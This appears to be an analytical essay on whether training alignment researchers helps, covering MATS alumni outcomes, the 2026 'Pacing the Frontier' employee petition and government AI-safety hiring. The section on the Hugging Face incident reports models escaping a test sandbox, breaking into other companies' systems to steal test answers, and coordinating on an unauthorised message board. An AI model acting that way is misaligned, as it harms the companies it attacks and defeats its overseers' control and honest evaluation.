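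But the agreements governed what former staff could say, and there is no comparable sign that Kokotajlo's exit changed how OpenAI tested or released a model. His exit also had an effect partly because the agreements looked so unreasonable. Nanda doubted that a researcher who resigned over restrictions on podcasts would cause the same stir, since most people would consider them normal.

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 is too recent to judge in the same way. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested and warned that AI could kill all humans. Giving up that money makes his warning more believable, because someone who only wanted attention could have waited until the equity vested. Anthropic's leaders called for a slowdown that same month, but he shouldn't get credit for that, since their call followed a summer of break-ins by AI models.

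The evidence so far suggests that resigning publicly can change what people are free to say and whom politicians read, but decisions about particular models still depend on people inside the company. Whether a researcher should leave depends heavily on who would replace them. If the replacement would be just as careful, the company loses little and the public gains a critic who knows how it works. That gain probably shrinks with each departure, since later resignations will get less news coverage.

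### Trainees who go into capabilities work

People who take safety jobs at a company at least intend to make its models safer, but some trainees end up making models more powerful instead. A commenter on Bergal's post asked how much capacity-building contributes to capabilities work and so shortens the time left to prepare. Someone replied with figures from MATS, a programme that gives newcomers a mentor, a stipend and a few months to do alignment research. In its survey of former participants, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently and 1.4% were working or interning on capabilities.

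The last figure, 1.4%, represents one of the 72 people who replied to MATS. MATS first published the figure as 7%, then removed two people who had not finished the programme in the period covered and two who had answered late. Counting the two late replies would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. The 72 replies came from 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes, and alumni who had gone into capabilities work may have been less eager to tell an alignment programme about it.

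The line between alignment and capabilities work is also blurry. Of the three people who called their work capabilities, MATS reported that one was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of a model's training, and another worked on both pretraining and alignment there. The third was working on start-ups meant to boost AI safety. People on the safety teams of companies that build large models generally counted themselves as working on alignment. Anyone who agrees with Soares about legitimacy, or with the older argument about alignment techniques, would count some of them as working on capabilities.

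A later comment under Bergal's post, apparently from someone at MATS, gave a ratio of 8 alumni in safety roles for every 1 in capabilities, based on tracking alumni over time. This is much lower than the 35 to 1 that the survey implies if independent researchers are left out. MATS said when advertising its summer 2026 programme that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. If the 8 to 1 ratio describes the same people, about 10% are in capabilities. MATS had trained 446 people by then, so that would be roughly 357 in safety and 45 in capabilities.

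Someone reviewed the profiles of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that 4.5% were at frontier AI companies outside the explicit safety teams. The count was quick and partly done by eye, and it would miss capabilities work at smaller firms. The real share for fellowships like these is probably between 4 and 10%.

Whether 8 to 1 is good enough depends on how much harm a capabilities hire does. Suppose a programme sends *S* people into safety and *C* into capabilities. Each safety hire does 1 unit of good and each capabilities hire does *k* units of harm, so the programme's effect is

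*S − kC*

which is positive only when *S/C* is greater than *k*. At 8 to 1, if the harm and the good are equal (*k* = 1), nine trainees produce 8 − 1 = 7 units of good. If a capabilities hire does ten times as much harm as a safety hire does good, they produce 8 − 10 = −2. At *k* = 100, the result is 8 − 100 = −92.

The comment that gave the 8 to 1 ratio also put the "net-neutral ratio" of new safety researchers to new capabilities researchers at about 1:100, and said 1:10 was not crazy. At 1:100, one safety hire makes up for 100 capabilities hires, so *k* is 0.01 and MATS's ratio is 800 times what it needs to break even. If the ratio is misread as 100 safety hires for each capabilities hire, MATS appears to fall far short.

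An earlier estimate supports that reading. In 2023, MATS estimated that one more typical scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 more typical capabilities researchers, which puts *k* between 0.1 and 0.2. MATS reasoned that safety still had more easy gains to be made and that most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation".

Another participant under Bergal's post used invented numbers to argue for a low *k*. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, so safety gains even though half the trainees went into capabilities work. If only this ratio matters, *k* is 0.1, because one more safety researcher enlarges the safety group by a thousandth, while one more capabilities researcher enlarges the capabilities group by a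 ten-thousandth. But if safety work also needs a certain number of calendar years, because governments act slowly or some experiments can't be rushed, anything that brings dangerous AI closer does harm that extra safety staff can't fully undo.

MATS's low estimate of *k* also assumes a typical capabilities researcher, and MATS alumni may not be typical. Someone on Anthropic's pretraining team is helping to build one of the most powerful models in the world, which is very different from working on image generation. For that person, *k* could easily be above 1. It is higher still if the critics are right that most alignment research is useless, because *k* compares the harm with the good that a safety hire does.

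Even a high *k* might not condemn the programme, because some trainees would have done capabilities work anyway. MATS noted that its typical scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and it believed that most would have ended up working in AI regardless. It also paid much less than an industry internship, which should put off people who mainly want an AI career. Let *p* be the share of the nine trainees who would otherwise have gone into equally harmful capabilities work. Without the programme they would do 9*pk* units of harm, so its effect at 8 to 1 becomes

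*8 − k + 9pk*

This is positive as long as *p* is above about 2% at *k* = 10, or above about 10% at *k* = 100. So if capabilities work is as harmful as its most pessimistic critics believe, drawing even a few people away from it does a lot of good.

The weak assumption is that those people would otherwise have done equally harmful work. That may hold for a physics student who was already heading for OpenAI, but not for one who would have spent a career on medical imaging. The programme may also make someone a stronger candidate for the jobs that critics worry about. In the 2024 survey, 49% of the MATS alumni said that it had increased their research or technical skills, which a company's pretraining team values as much as its safety team does. Still, the programme looks beneficial unless *k* is well above 8 and almost nobody was already on the way to a frontier company. This seems unlikely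 for a group recruited largely from machine learning and related subjects.

### Whether concern about AI risk created the companies

These calculations treat trainees as roughly interchangeable, but one founder can have more effect than hundreds of employees. Another participant under Bergal's post argued that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all resulted from earlier efforts to get people interested in catastrophic risk. The participant thought that capacity-building had probably done much more harm than good so far if the companies are counted among its effects, but that it wasn't clear they should be.

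History partly supports this. Shane Legg wrote about the dangers of advanced AI before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they wanted to keep the technology from harming people or concentrating power, and Open Philanthropy, as Bergal's employer was then called, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Former OpenAI staff who wanted more attention to safety founded Anthropic in 2021. But other things also produced these companies, including their founders' ambition and the success of neural networks in the years before OpenAI began. Google had its own large AI research group and didn't need any of the three companies to invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

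Bergal replied that anyone who blames capacity-building for the companies must also credit it with the wider movement concerned about catastrophic risk. She thought the world would be worse off without that movement. Powerful AI might have arrived somewhat later, but she doubted the delay would have been long enough for society to improve much, and people would have been less aware of the danger. Another participant agreed that the benefits had to be counted as broadly as the costs, including a long public record of worrying about AI before it was fashionable, which people can now turn to for ideas. This participant still found it "pretty plausible" that the net effect was strongly negative.

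Bergal's point about consistent accounting is correct, but it doesn't settle which side is larger. That depends on how much later powerful AI would otherwise have come and what people would have done with the extra time. Nobody in the exchange estimated either. Bergal's employer also funded both OpenAI and much of the movement, so she isn't a neutral judge of the balance.

Her argument is stronger for the future, because so much money and talent now goes into AI for ordinary commercial reasons that the next group of trainees can speed it up much less than a few founders could in 2010 or 2015. Some risk remains, since MATS says that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, and Anthropic also began as a company devoted to safety. With a rough count of 357 alumni in safety and 45 in capabilities, and *k* at 0.1, the programme's total is about 350 units of good, all of which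 a single start-up could cancel if it grew into another frontier company. The other participant therefore preferred to judge each programme by where it sends people, and would approve of those that help others understand AI accurately but not those that mostly send people to places that reward building more powerful systems.

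## When AI company employees call for caution together

It is harder for a company to replace a thousand employees who speak out than to replace one. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of competing AI companies signed a joint request for caution, the best evidence so far of a constituency for caution inside the industry. The request supports the case for a large alignment workforce only if alignment researchers helped bring it about and it achieved something.

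### Why some protests spread and others stop

Many people will object only if enough others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. His main example was a riot, but an open letter works in much the same way.

Suppose 100 employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 signs the letter without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 then signs, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have signed. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first person would still sign but nobody would follow, and the letter would end with one name. The two groups have almost identical opinions, but an outsider would think that the first was united and that the second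 letter came from one eccentric employee.

If *F(r)* is the number of people whose threshold is *r* or lower, the number of signatures stops growing when it reaches an *r* where *F(r) = r*. In the first group, *F(0)* = 1, *F(1)* = 2, *F(2)* = 3 and so on, so the number grows to 100. In the second group, *F(0)* = 1 and *F(1)* = 1, so it stops at 1.

One newcomer can therefore have a large effect or none. If the newcomer to the second group has a threshold of 1, all 101 people sign. If the newcomer's threshold is 50, the letter still has one name. Alignment researchers probably have lower thresholds than most of their colleagues, because many took their jobs out of worry about AI. But suppose a company's 40 safety staff will sign readily, while everyone else wants to see 60 names first. Hiring ten more safety researchers adds only their ten names. Hiring twenty brings the total to 60, and the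 rest of the company starts to sign.

Granovetter's model assumes that people can see how many others have joined. Inside a company, and especially between rival companies, they often can't. Two chief scientists might both want a slower pace, and each might have heard from a friend that the other does too. Neither knows that the other has heard, so each still fears that raising the subject would look like weakness. They lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If both scientists sign the same public page, their wish for a slower pace becomes common knowledge between them.

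John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote on the website of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that he signed the July letter because it would help establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, hoped coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies could see that the others also wanted to slow down.

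Whether Klingner is right depends on what each company wants. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose two companies each get 3 units of benefit if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company then always does better by racing, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Common knowledge doesn't change this, so only an enforceable rule will help.

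But suppose a company gains only 2 by racing while its rival slows down, perhaps because its leaders also fear losing control of what they build. If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Slowing down is better whenever *p* is above one half. A public letter could raise *p* above that level, and Klingner's hope makes sense only in this milder situation.

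### What the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared online on 28 July 2026. Its signatories wrote that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said society might need an option to buy time, but competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone, and the world had no tools for slowing all of them together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

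The employees didn't say what the tools would be. One would presumably be an agreement between governments, and another might be a way to check what a rival is doing with its computers. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, cites a finding from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that outsiders can exactly reproduce the numbers inside a running model if its operator reports enough information. An inspector could perhaps use this to rerun part of a computation and see whether a company had described it honestly.

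The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or say when a slowdown should begin or who should decide. Some news reports missed this. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which carried a CNN report, said that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

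The mild wording probably made so many signatures possible. As thezvi pointed out, people could sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or whether it was time to act, and the word "stop" would have deterred many of them. Nate Soares was glad the statement existed but thought it was much too soft. He said "address emerging risks" could mean anything from today's escaped models to machines replacing humanity. He would have preferred the signatories to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

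Soares's complaint shows what the signatories gave up to reach that number. The list makes it common knowledge that over a thousand insiders want the option of a slowdown, but not that they would use it. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't be excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a badly designed attempt could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cited both as evidence that signing didn't mean agreement.

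### How the list grew, and a forecast it seemed to refute

The petition had more than 1,100 signatures by the afternoon of its first day. Bloomberg had earlier reported that employees were circulating it (Rachel Metz and Shirin Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). The website soon showed 1,171 names, then 1,224. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gave a count of 1,324 on 2 August, and the count later reached 1,386.

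So most of the growth came before the public could see it. Collecting names privately sensibly avoids the threshold problem, because nobody has to be the only person on a public list. The option to sign anonymously also helped. In a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first evening, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names even though their chief executives might support the petition.

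The signatories included senior people from fiercely competing companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, along with several of his co-founders. Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, also signed, as did Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, by then at his own company, Safe Superintelligence, added his name within days. Elon Musk's company, xAI, was notably absent.

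Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the request. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely. Sam Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, though Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that he had credited the company's researchers. Employees put little pressure on their employer by making a request it helped write, but they may still put pressure on a government that would otherwise hear the same thing only from executives with products to sell.

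A year earlier, Neel Nanda had doubted that many staff would speak out. When Soares wanted researchers to ask the world to shut down every AI company, including their own, Nanda said he would be pretty shocked if more than 50 of the thousands of employees would do it. Another participant agreed that 50 might be hard to reach, but thought even 12 respected people at one company would gradually change what their colleagues felt able to say.

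The final count of 1,386 is almost 28 times Nanda's figure, and Nanda signed too. But his forecast may well have been right, because the signatories were asking for much less. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed while saying that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Perhaps ten of the 70 or so people who commented on the first day wanted a slowdown now or soon. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want an indefinite ban, which came closest to what Soares had in mind. Commenters aren't a fair sample of the signatories, but nothing on the list shows that Nanda was wrong.

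Nanda had also worried that public statements would make companies see safety researchers as troublemakers. This petition drew endorsements instead, presumably because it didn't embarrass anyone and called for action by others.

### What alignment researchers contributed

It is unclear which employees started the petition. Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026) named two non-profits that supported it, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Encode describes its work as advocating for laws, building coalitions and influencing leaders, and says it helped pass an Illinois law requiring outside audits of frontier AI companies. Alignment researchers don't usually have these campaigning skills.

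By a rough count, 40 of the 867 people who signed by name on the first day (just under 5%) listed a job title that mentions safety, alignment, interpretability or something similar. The true share is higher, because most signatories gave no team. For example, Jan Leike, who used to lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, is listed only as an employee of Anthropic.

Technical safety staff probably made up no more than about a quarter of the 1,134 first-day signatories. Stephen McAleese counted 90 such staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta in 2025. Even if there were 300 by July 2026 and all of them signed, more than 800 signatures would have come from people who do other work.

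Their names may also have been more persuasive. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, so his job is to build the models that a slowdown would delay. He wrote that the models did more of this work every month, and that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society. A politician could dismiss an alignment researcher's concern as professional habit more easily than Joseph's.

A tally by Andrew Trask, which thezvi quoted, divided each company's signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn:

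| Company | Employees | Signatures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

Anthropic also had the most safety staff in McAleese's count, so this pattern fits the idea that safety researchers make their colleagues more cautious. But Anthropic has attracted worried people to all kinds of jobs since its founders left OpenAI, and its chief executive had signed, which made signing easy for everybody below him. The tally can't distinguish between these explanations.

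Alignment researchers can fairly claim credit for the idea behind the petition, since they were writing about AI systems that improve themselves and escape human control long before most of the signatories joined the industry. But some of that credit belongs to a few early thinkers rather than to a workforce of a thousand, and this history doesn't show that the next thousand trainees would produce another petition. Most trainees couldn't sign this one, because it was meant for employees of frontier AI companies.

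### Whether the Hugging Face incident would have produced it anyway

A week before the petition appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked another company. In mid-July, it had been testing the hacking ability of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model. The test took place in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to keep a model off the internet.

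The models found a previously unknown flaw that let them out. Nolan recounted that they then used stolen credentials and further weaknesses to break into the systems running Hugging Face's live service, and took the answers to the test they were sitting. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* reported that the models also targeted the company Modal Labs. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its own and reported it to law enforcement, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

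In August 2026 METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. People who signed in July knew none of this, but they knew that a leading company had lost control of its models and that the victim had noticed before the company did.

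An incident like this could persuade hundreds of engineers to sign something without help from alignment researchers. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, commented that it was a clear warning sign. Everybody also heard about the incident at the same time, which is another way to create common knowledge.

But the idea was older than the incident. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, arguing that people should be able to slow or temporarily stop dangerous AI work. A week would also have been a short time for staff at nearly a dozen rival firms to agree on wording. If the incident had been the main reason for signing, one might expect the largest share of signatures at OpenAI, where it happened, rather than at Anthropic. The petition would probably have appeared without the break-in, but with fewer names and much less attention.

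### What happened after the letter

In the summer of 2026, the petition's signatories were competing with several other groups for Washington's attention. Four days before the petition, technology companies published a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run. Willison counted 235 signatories to that letter, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Governments cannot easily recall such models after release, so widespread open weights would make a coordinated slowdown harder. OpenAI had therefore endorsed two letters whose aims were in tension. On the same day as the petition, Mark Zuckerberg argued that giving everyone access to powerful AI was safer than letting a few companies or governments control it.

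Altman said he had talked to the White House about the need to pace AI development. Axios reported that he wanted the government, rather than any one company, to hold the tools and make the decisions. In September, Pachocki said he expected developers to slow their work voluntarily. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported this alongside a warning that Jacob Coxon gave a day later, after leaving Anthropic. Coxon had signed the petition in July, so at least one signatory later did something that cost him money.

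On 12 September, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk posted that "Dario is right". Amodei's company had wanted a pause mechanism since June, so the petition, which the essay's title echoes, can't have converted him. But it may have reassured him that many employees at his company and its rivals would support a slower pace. A chief executive who slows down risks losing impatient employees to a faster company, and that risk is smaller if people throughout the industry have publicly accepted the idea.

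The US government, whose help the signatories had requested, was less receptive. By 14 September, Axios reported, President Trump had rejected guardrails on AI and said that the only one needed was a strong and smart president. Yet on 25 September, after his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for warning China about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with another exchange due by November. China called it simply an AI dialogue. On 29 September Trump signed the voluntary accord with AI companies, and the Associated Press reported that he had vowed never to "stifle" the technology.

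The dialogue with China is the closest thing to the international effort the signatories wanted, but its coming two months after their petition is not enough reason to credit them with it. The two presidents were already dealing with trade and military matters, the Chinese model Kimi K3 had just reached the level of the best American ones, and an American company's models had broken into other companies' computers. Any of these could explain why the governments wanted to talk. Trump's comments that month also suggest he had not accepted the petition's main premise. An incident channel lets one government warn another when something has gone wrong, whereas pacing would require each to check how fast the other is developing AI.

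Other developments stemmed more clearly from the Hugging Face incident than from the petition. California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November cited the attack. OpenAI also introduced outside evaluators that month, but more because of promises that Amodei and Altman had made in September. In Congress, a bipartisan bill raised the possibility that the government could shut down dangerous AI systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. None of these steps, from July to the end of November, gave anyone a way to slow several companies at once.

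The petition's influence may be hard to see. One reader who sometimes talks to policymakers commented under thezvi's post that such letters are very useful, because officials don't know which technical warnings matter and a credible public signal helps them justify acting. Another reader expected the petition to fail, because employees' letters work when they pressure management and this one was meant to change government policy. Earlier campaigns support much of the second reader's argument.

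### When employees and scientists have succeeded before

The most powerful employee letter at an AI company so far defended a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. He returned within five days. The directors could meet the demand by themselves, and the company would have had little value without its staff. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so they had a financial reason to want the company rescued.

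That episode fits the threshold model well. Once most of a department has signed, refusing stands out, and people with doubts may sign to avoid trouble. Even Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed the letter. Employees who band together this way can push for speed as easily as for caution, and a board trying to restrain its company may find that they oppose it.

In 2018, Google's staff used similar pressure to push for restraint. The company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees, around 5% of the workforce, signed a letter objecting to it, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Palantir and other contractors continued the work. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) noted that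 Google had reversed its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

5% of a company's employees can be enough to change what it does, at least for a while, if management can grant the request and the contract isn't worth a long fight. The Maven campaign changed what Google did for about seven years but had much less effect on what the Pentagon could buy. "Pacing the Frontier" tried to avoid this difficulty by asking for a rule that would cover everybody.

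Military work caused another protest in February 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance at home or fully autonomous weapons, and employees of Google and OpenAI asked their own companies to refuse the same uses. Axios initially counted just over 200 signatures. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported nearly a thousand, after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Unlike July's petition, this one gained most of its signatures while the running total was public. But the two companies were reportedly negotiating to take over the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

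The number of signatories mattered less for *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that Daniel Kokotajlo helped to organise in June 2024. Only 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, six of them anonymously. They asked companies not to punish staff who criticise them over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts. In September 2025, California passed a law that protects employees of frontier AI companies who report catastrophic risks. The letter deserves only part of the credit, because legislators had already considered similar protections before it. Still, 13 people with first-hand knowledge and a specific complaint gave lawmakers something they could put in a bill, which the more than a thousand signatories of a vaguer request have not clearly done so far.

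The physicists who built the atomic bomb are the nearest parallel to a workforce asking for international control of its own invention. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused publicly stated terms of surrender. The petition did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima. After the war, scientists from the bomb project founded what became the Federation of American Scientists and opposed a bill that they feared would leave atomic energy under military control. Congress instead passed a law in 1946 that created a civilian commission. But the scientists' larger aim, international control of atomic weapons, failed that year when the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections and enforcement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

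The physicists succeeded in Congress, where good arguments and persistent lobbying could win a majority. A reader who commented on the 2026 petition was therefore too pessimistic in citing them as proof that scientists have little political influence. International control was harder because it needed the consent of a rival government that distrusted the whole plan, and no number of American physicists could supply that. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" have also chosen a goal that depends on a rival's consent.

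They also did not threaten to stop work if Washington refused, and a strike by 4% of the staff would not have stopped the companies anyway. OpenAI's employees had far more power in 2023 because nearly all of them were ready to leave and the company could not have carried on without them. thezvi expects AI employees to lose their leverage over time and urged them to organise soon. Anthropic said in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and managers have less reason to fear a walkout as AI systems become able to do more of a company's research.

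## Supplying experts to governments and auditors

A government can restrain an AI company whether or not the company's staff would walk out, but it first has to find out what the company's models can do. If neither the government nor an independent auditor has experts who can find out, officials have to rely on what the company tells them. Supplying these experts is the easiest indirect effect of training alignment researchers to check, because governments advertise the jobs.

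### What the experts do

Some of these experts test models. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave an example in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A tester who checks only whether an agent's flight booking is correct can miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way. Someone has to read every step and notice when a model has cheated on the test.

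Others write standards. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and gives its developer extra duties. If somebody finds a way to train an equally capable model with a twentieth of the computation, a model that used to need 4 × 10²⁵ operations will need only 2 × 10²⁴, and the presumption will no longer cover it. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, says in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that setting such thresholds takes people who know how companies train and deploy models.

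Regulators also have to read what companies report about their own models. Since August 2026, companies have had to answer the EU AI Office's requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models, a change Pisonero Hernández explained shortly beforehand in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If a company reported that its model failed a hacking test, an expert would ask how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, and whether it tried and failed or refused. A refusal is weak evidence of what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

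After an incident involving AI agents, someone has to work out from the records what they did and why. In October 2026 the British government set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate agents that go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

Ministers also need advice, sometimes within hours. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. A minister deciding whether to take a hospital's systems offline that day needed someone who could explain how likely an attack was.

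Alignment researchers are well prepared to test models and investigate agents because these tasks resemble their ordinary work, but it is less clear that they are prepared to draft regulations or brief a minister.

### From a research paper to a public fund

Geoffrey Irving's career shows how an alignment researcher's knowledge can shape a government decision. At OpenAI, he wrote *AI safety via debate* (2018) with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. The paper proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Irving then worked on alignment at DeepMind, and in 2024 he joined the UK's AI Security Institute, where he became chief scientist.

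In 2025 the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which pays outside teams to work on problems that include the theory of debate. By June 2026 it had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams, according to the institute's job advertisement *Director AISI*. Few ministers or career civil servants could tell whether a proposed proof about debate was worth a grant, but the institute could because it employed people who had worked on the question.

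It is harder to say what would have happened without Irving. He had capable colleagues, and the institute might have hired another researcher who would have recommended something similar. Some of the money came from AI companies, including Anthropic. Irving, himself an alignment researcher, also helped the government decide to fund more alignment research, and that decision is worth little if critics of the research are right.

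The institute also claims that its tests have led developers to make "concrete safety improvements". That would be a more useful result, but the claim comes from the institute's own advertisement for a new director, and the companies made the final decisions.

Jade Leung, who used to lead OpenAI's governance team, was by June 2026 both the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. But her doctorate at Oxford was about who would govern AI, so her career is better evidence for training policy specialists than for training alignment researchers.

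### Staff, pay and vacancies

The British institute is the largest of the three main government employers. In its June advertisement, it reported about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. In August 2025 it had reported about 250, about 90 of them technical. Stephen McAleese counted only 50 technical staff there in 2025, another sign that his figure for the whole field was low.

The institute can hire quickly because the government exempted it from some of the usual rules. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the institute got permission to fill some posts without open competition, on the grounds that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. It can also hire technical staff of almost any nationality, and it pays them an allowance on top of the civil service salary. In 2025 it advertised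 research posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 in total. The director's post, advertised in 2026, pays £100,000 to £162,500.

The AI Security Institute was still recruiting researchers in September 2026, when applications closed for a post described in its *Misuse Red Team*. By late November, its *Careers* page seemed to list no technical research vacancies. That may change, since the October Budget gave the institute another £120 million. Its annual budget had been about £66 million, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint.

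The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. It belongs to NIST, the federal standards agency, and until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its new name. The centre publishes no headcount, but if each employee cost $250,000 including overheads and it spent nothing on computing, its budget would pay for only 40 people.

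When NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation advertised for a technical employee to evaluate AI, NIST used a special power to hire directly because of "a severe shortage of candidates". Pay is one likely reason for the shortage. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, federal salaries are capped at around $250,000, a fraction of what AI companies pay even average technical staff. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to make the centre permanent by law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year.

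The EU AI Office has more legal power than either and finds it harder to recruit. In 2026 it had over 140 staff, including more than 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The safety and compliance units together had 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 more posts for 2027, subject to budget. Only one of the four job profiles advertised is for technologists, and the others are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff.

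Applicants for the EU posts must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a multiple-choice test. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended up to six years. Transformer found the office advertising salaries between $55,000 and $120,000 in 2025, although EU staff pay little tax. Hiring took so many months that some applicants accepted other jobs. At least two of the office's staff moved to the British institute that year.

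Even if the Commission fills all 40 posts, the two units will have 111 people. The policy group Pour Demain wants at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has asked for at least 200 in the two units.

### How many jobs the new promises would create

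Private auditors will need technical staff too. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires outside audits of frontier AI companies every year from 2028. The White House accord of September 2026 commits six companies to having an external auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and OpenAI has begun with four organisations. California's AB 1405 concerns a public registry of AI auditors, which would help customers find an auditor but wouldn't by itself require anyone to hire one.

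None of these promises includes a number of posts, so any total depends on guesses. The estimate below counts full-time technical staff. The high British figure is based on the assumption that the government spreads the £120 million over three years and the institute spends half of it on staff. The high American figure is based on the assumption that Congress gives the centre the $100 million Obernolte suggests and half of the increase goes on staff. Both figures also depend on the assumption that half the new staff are technical.

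| Source of demand | Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
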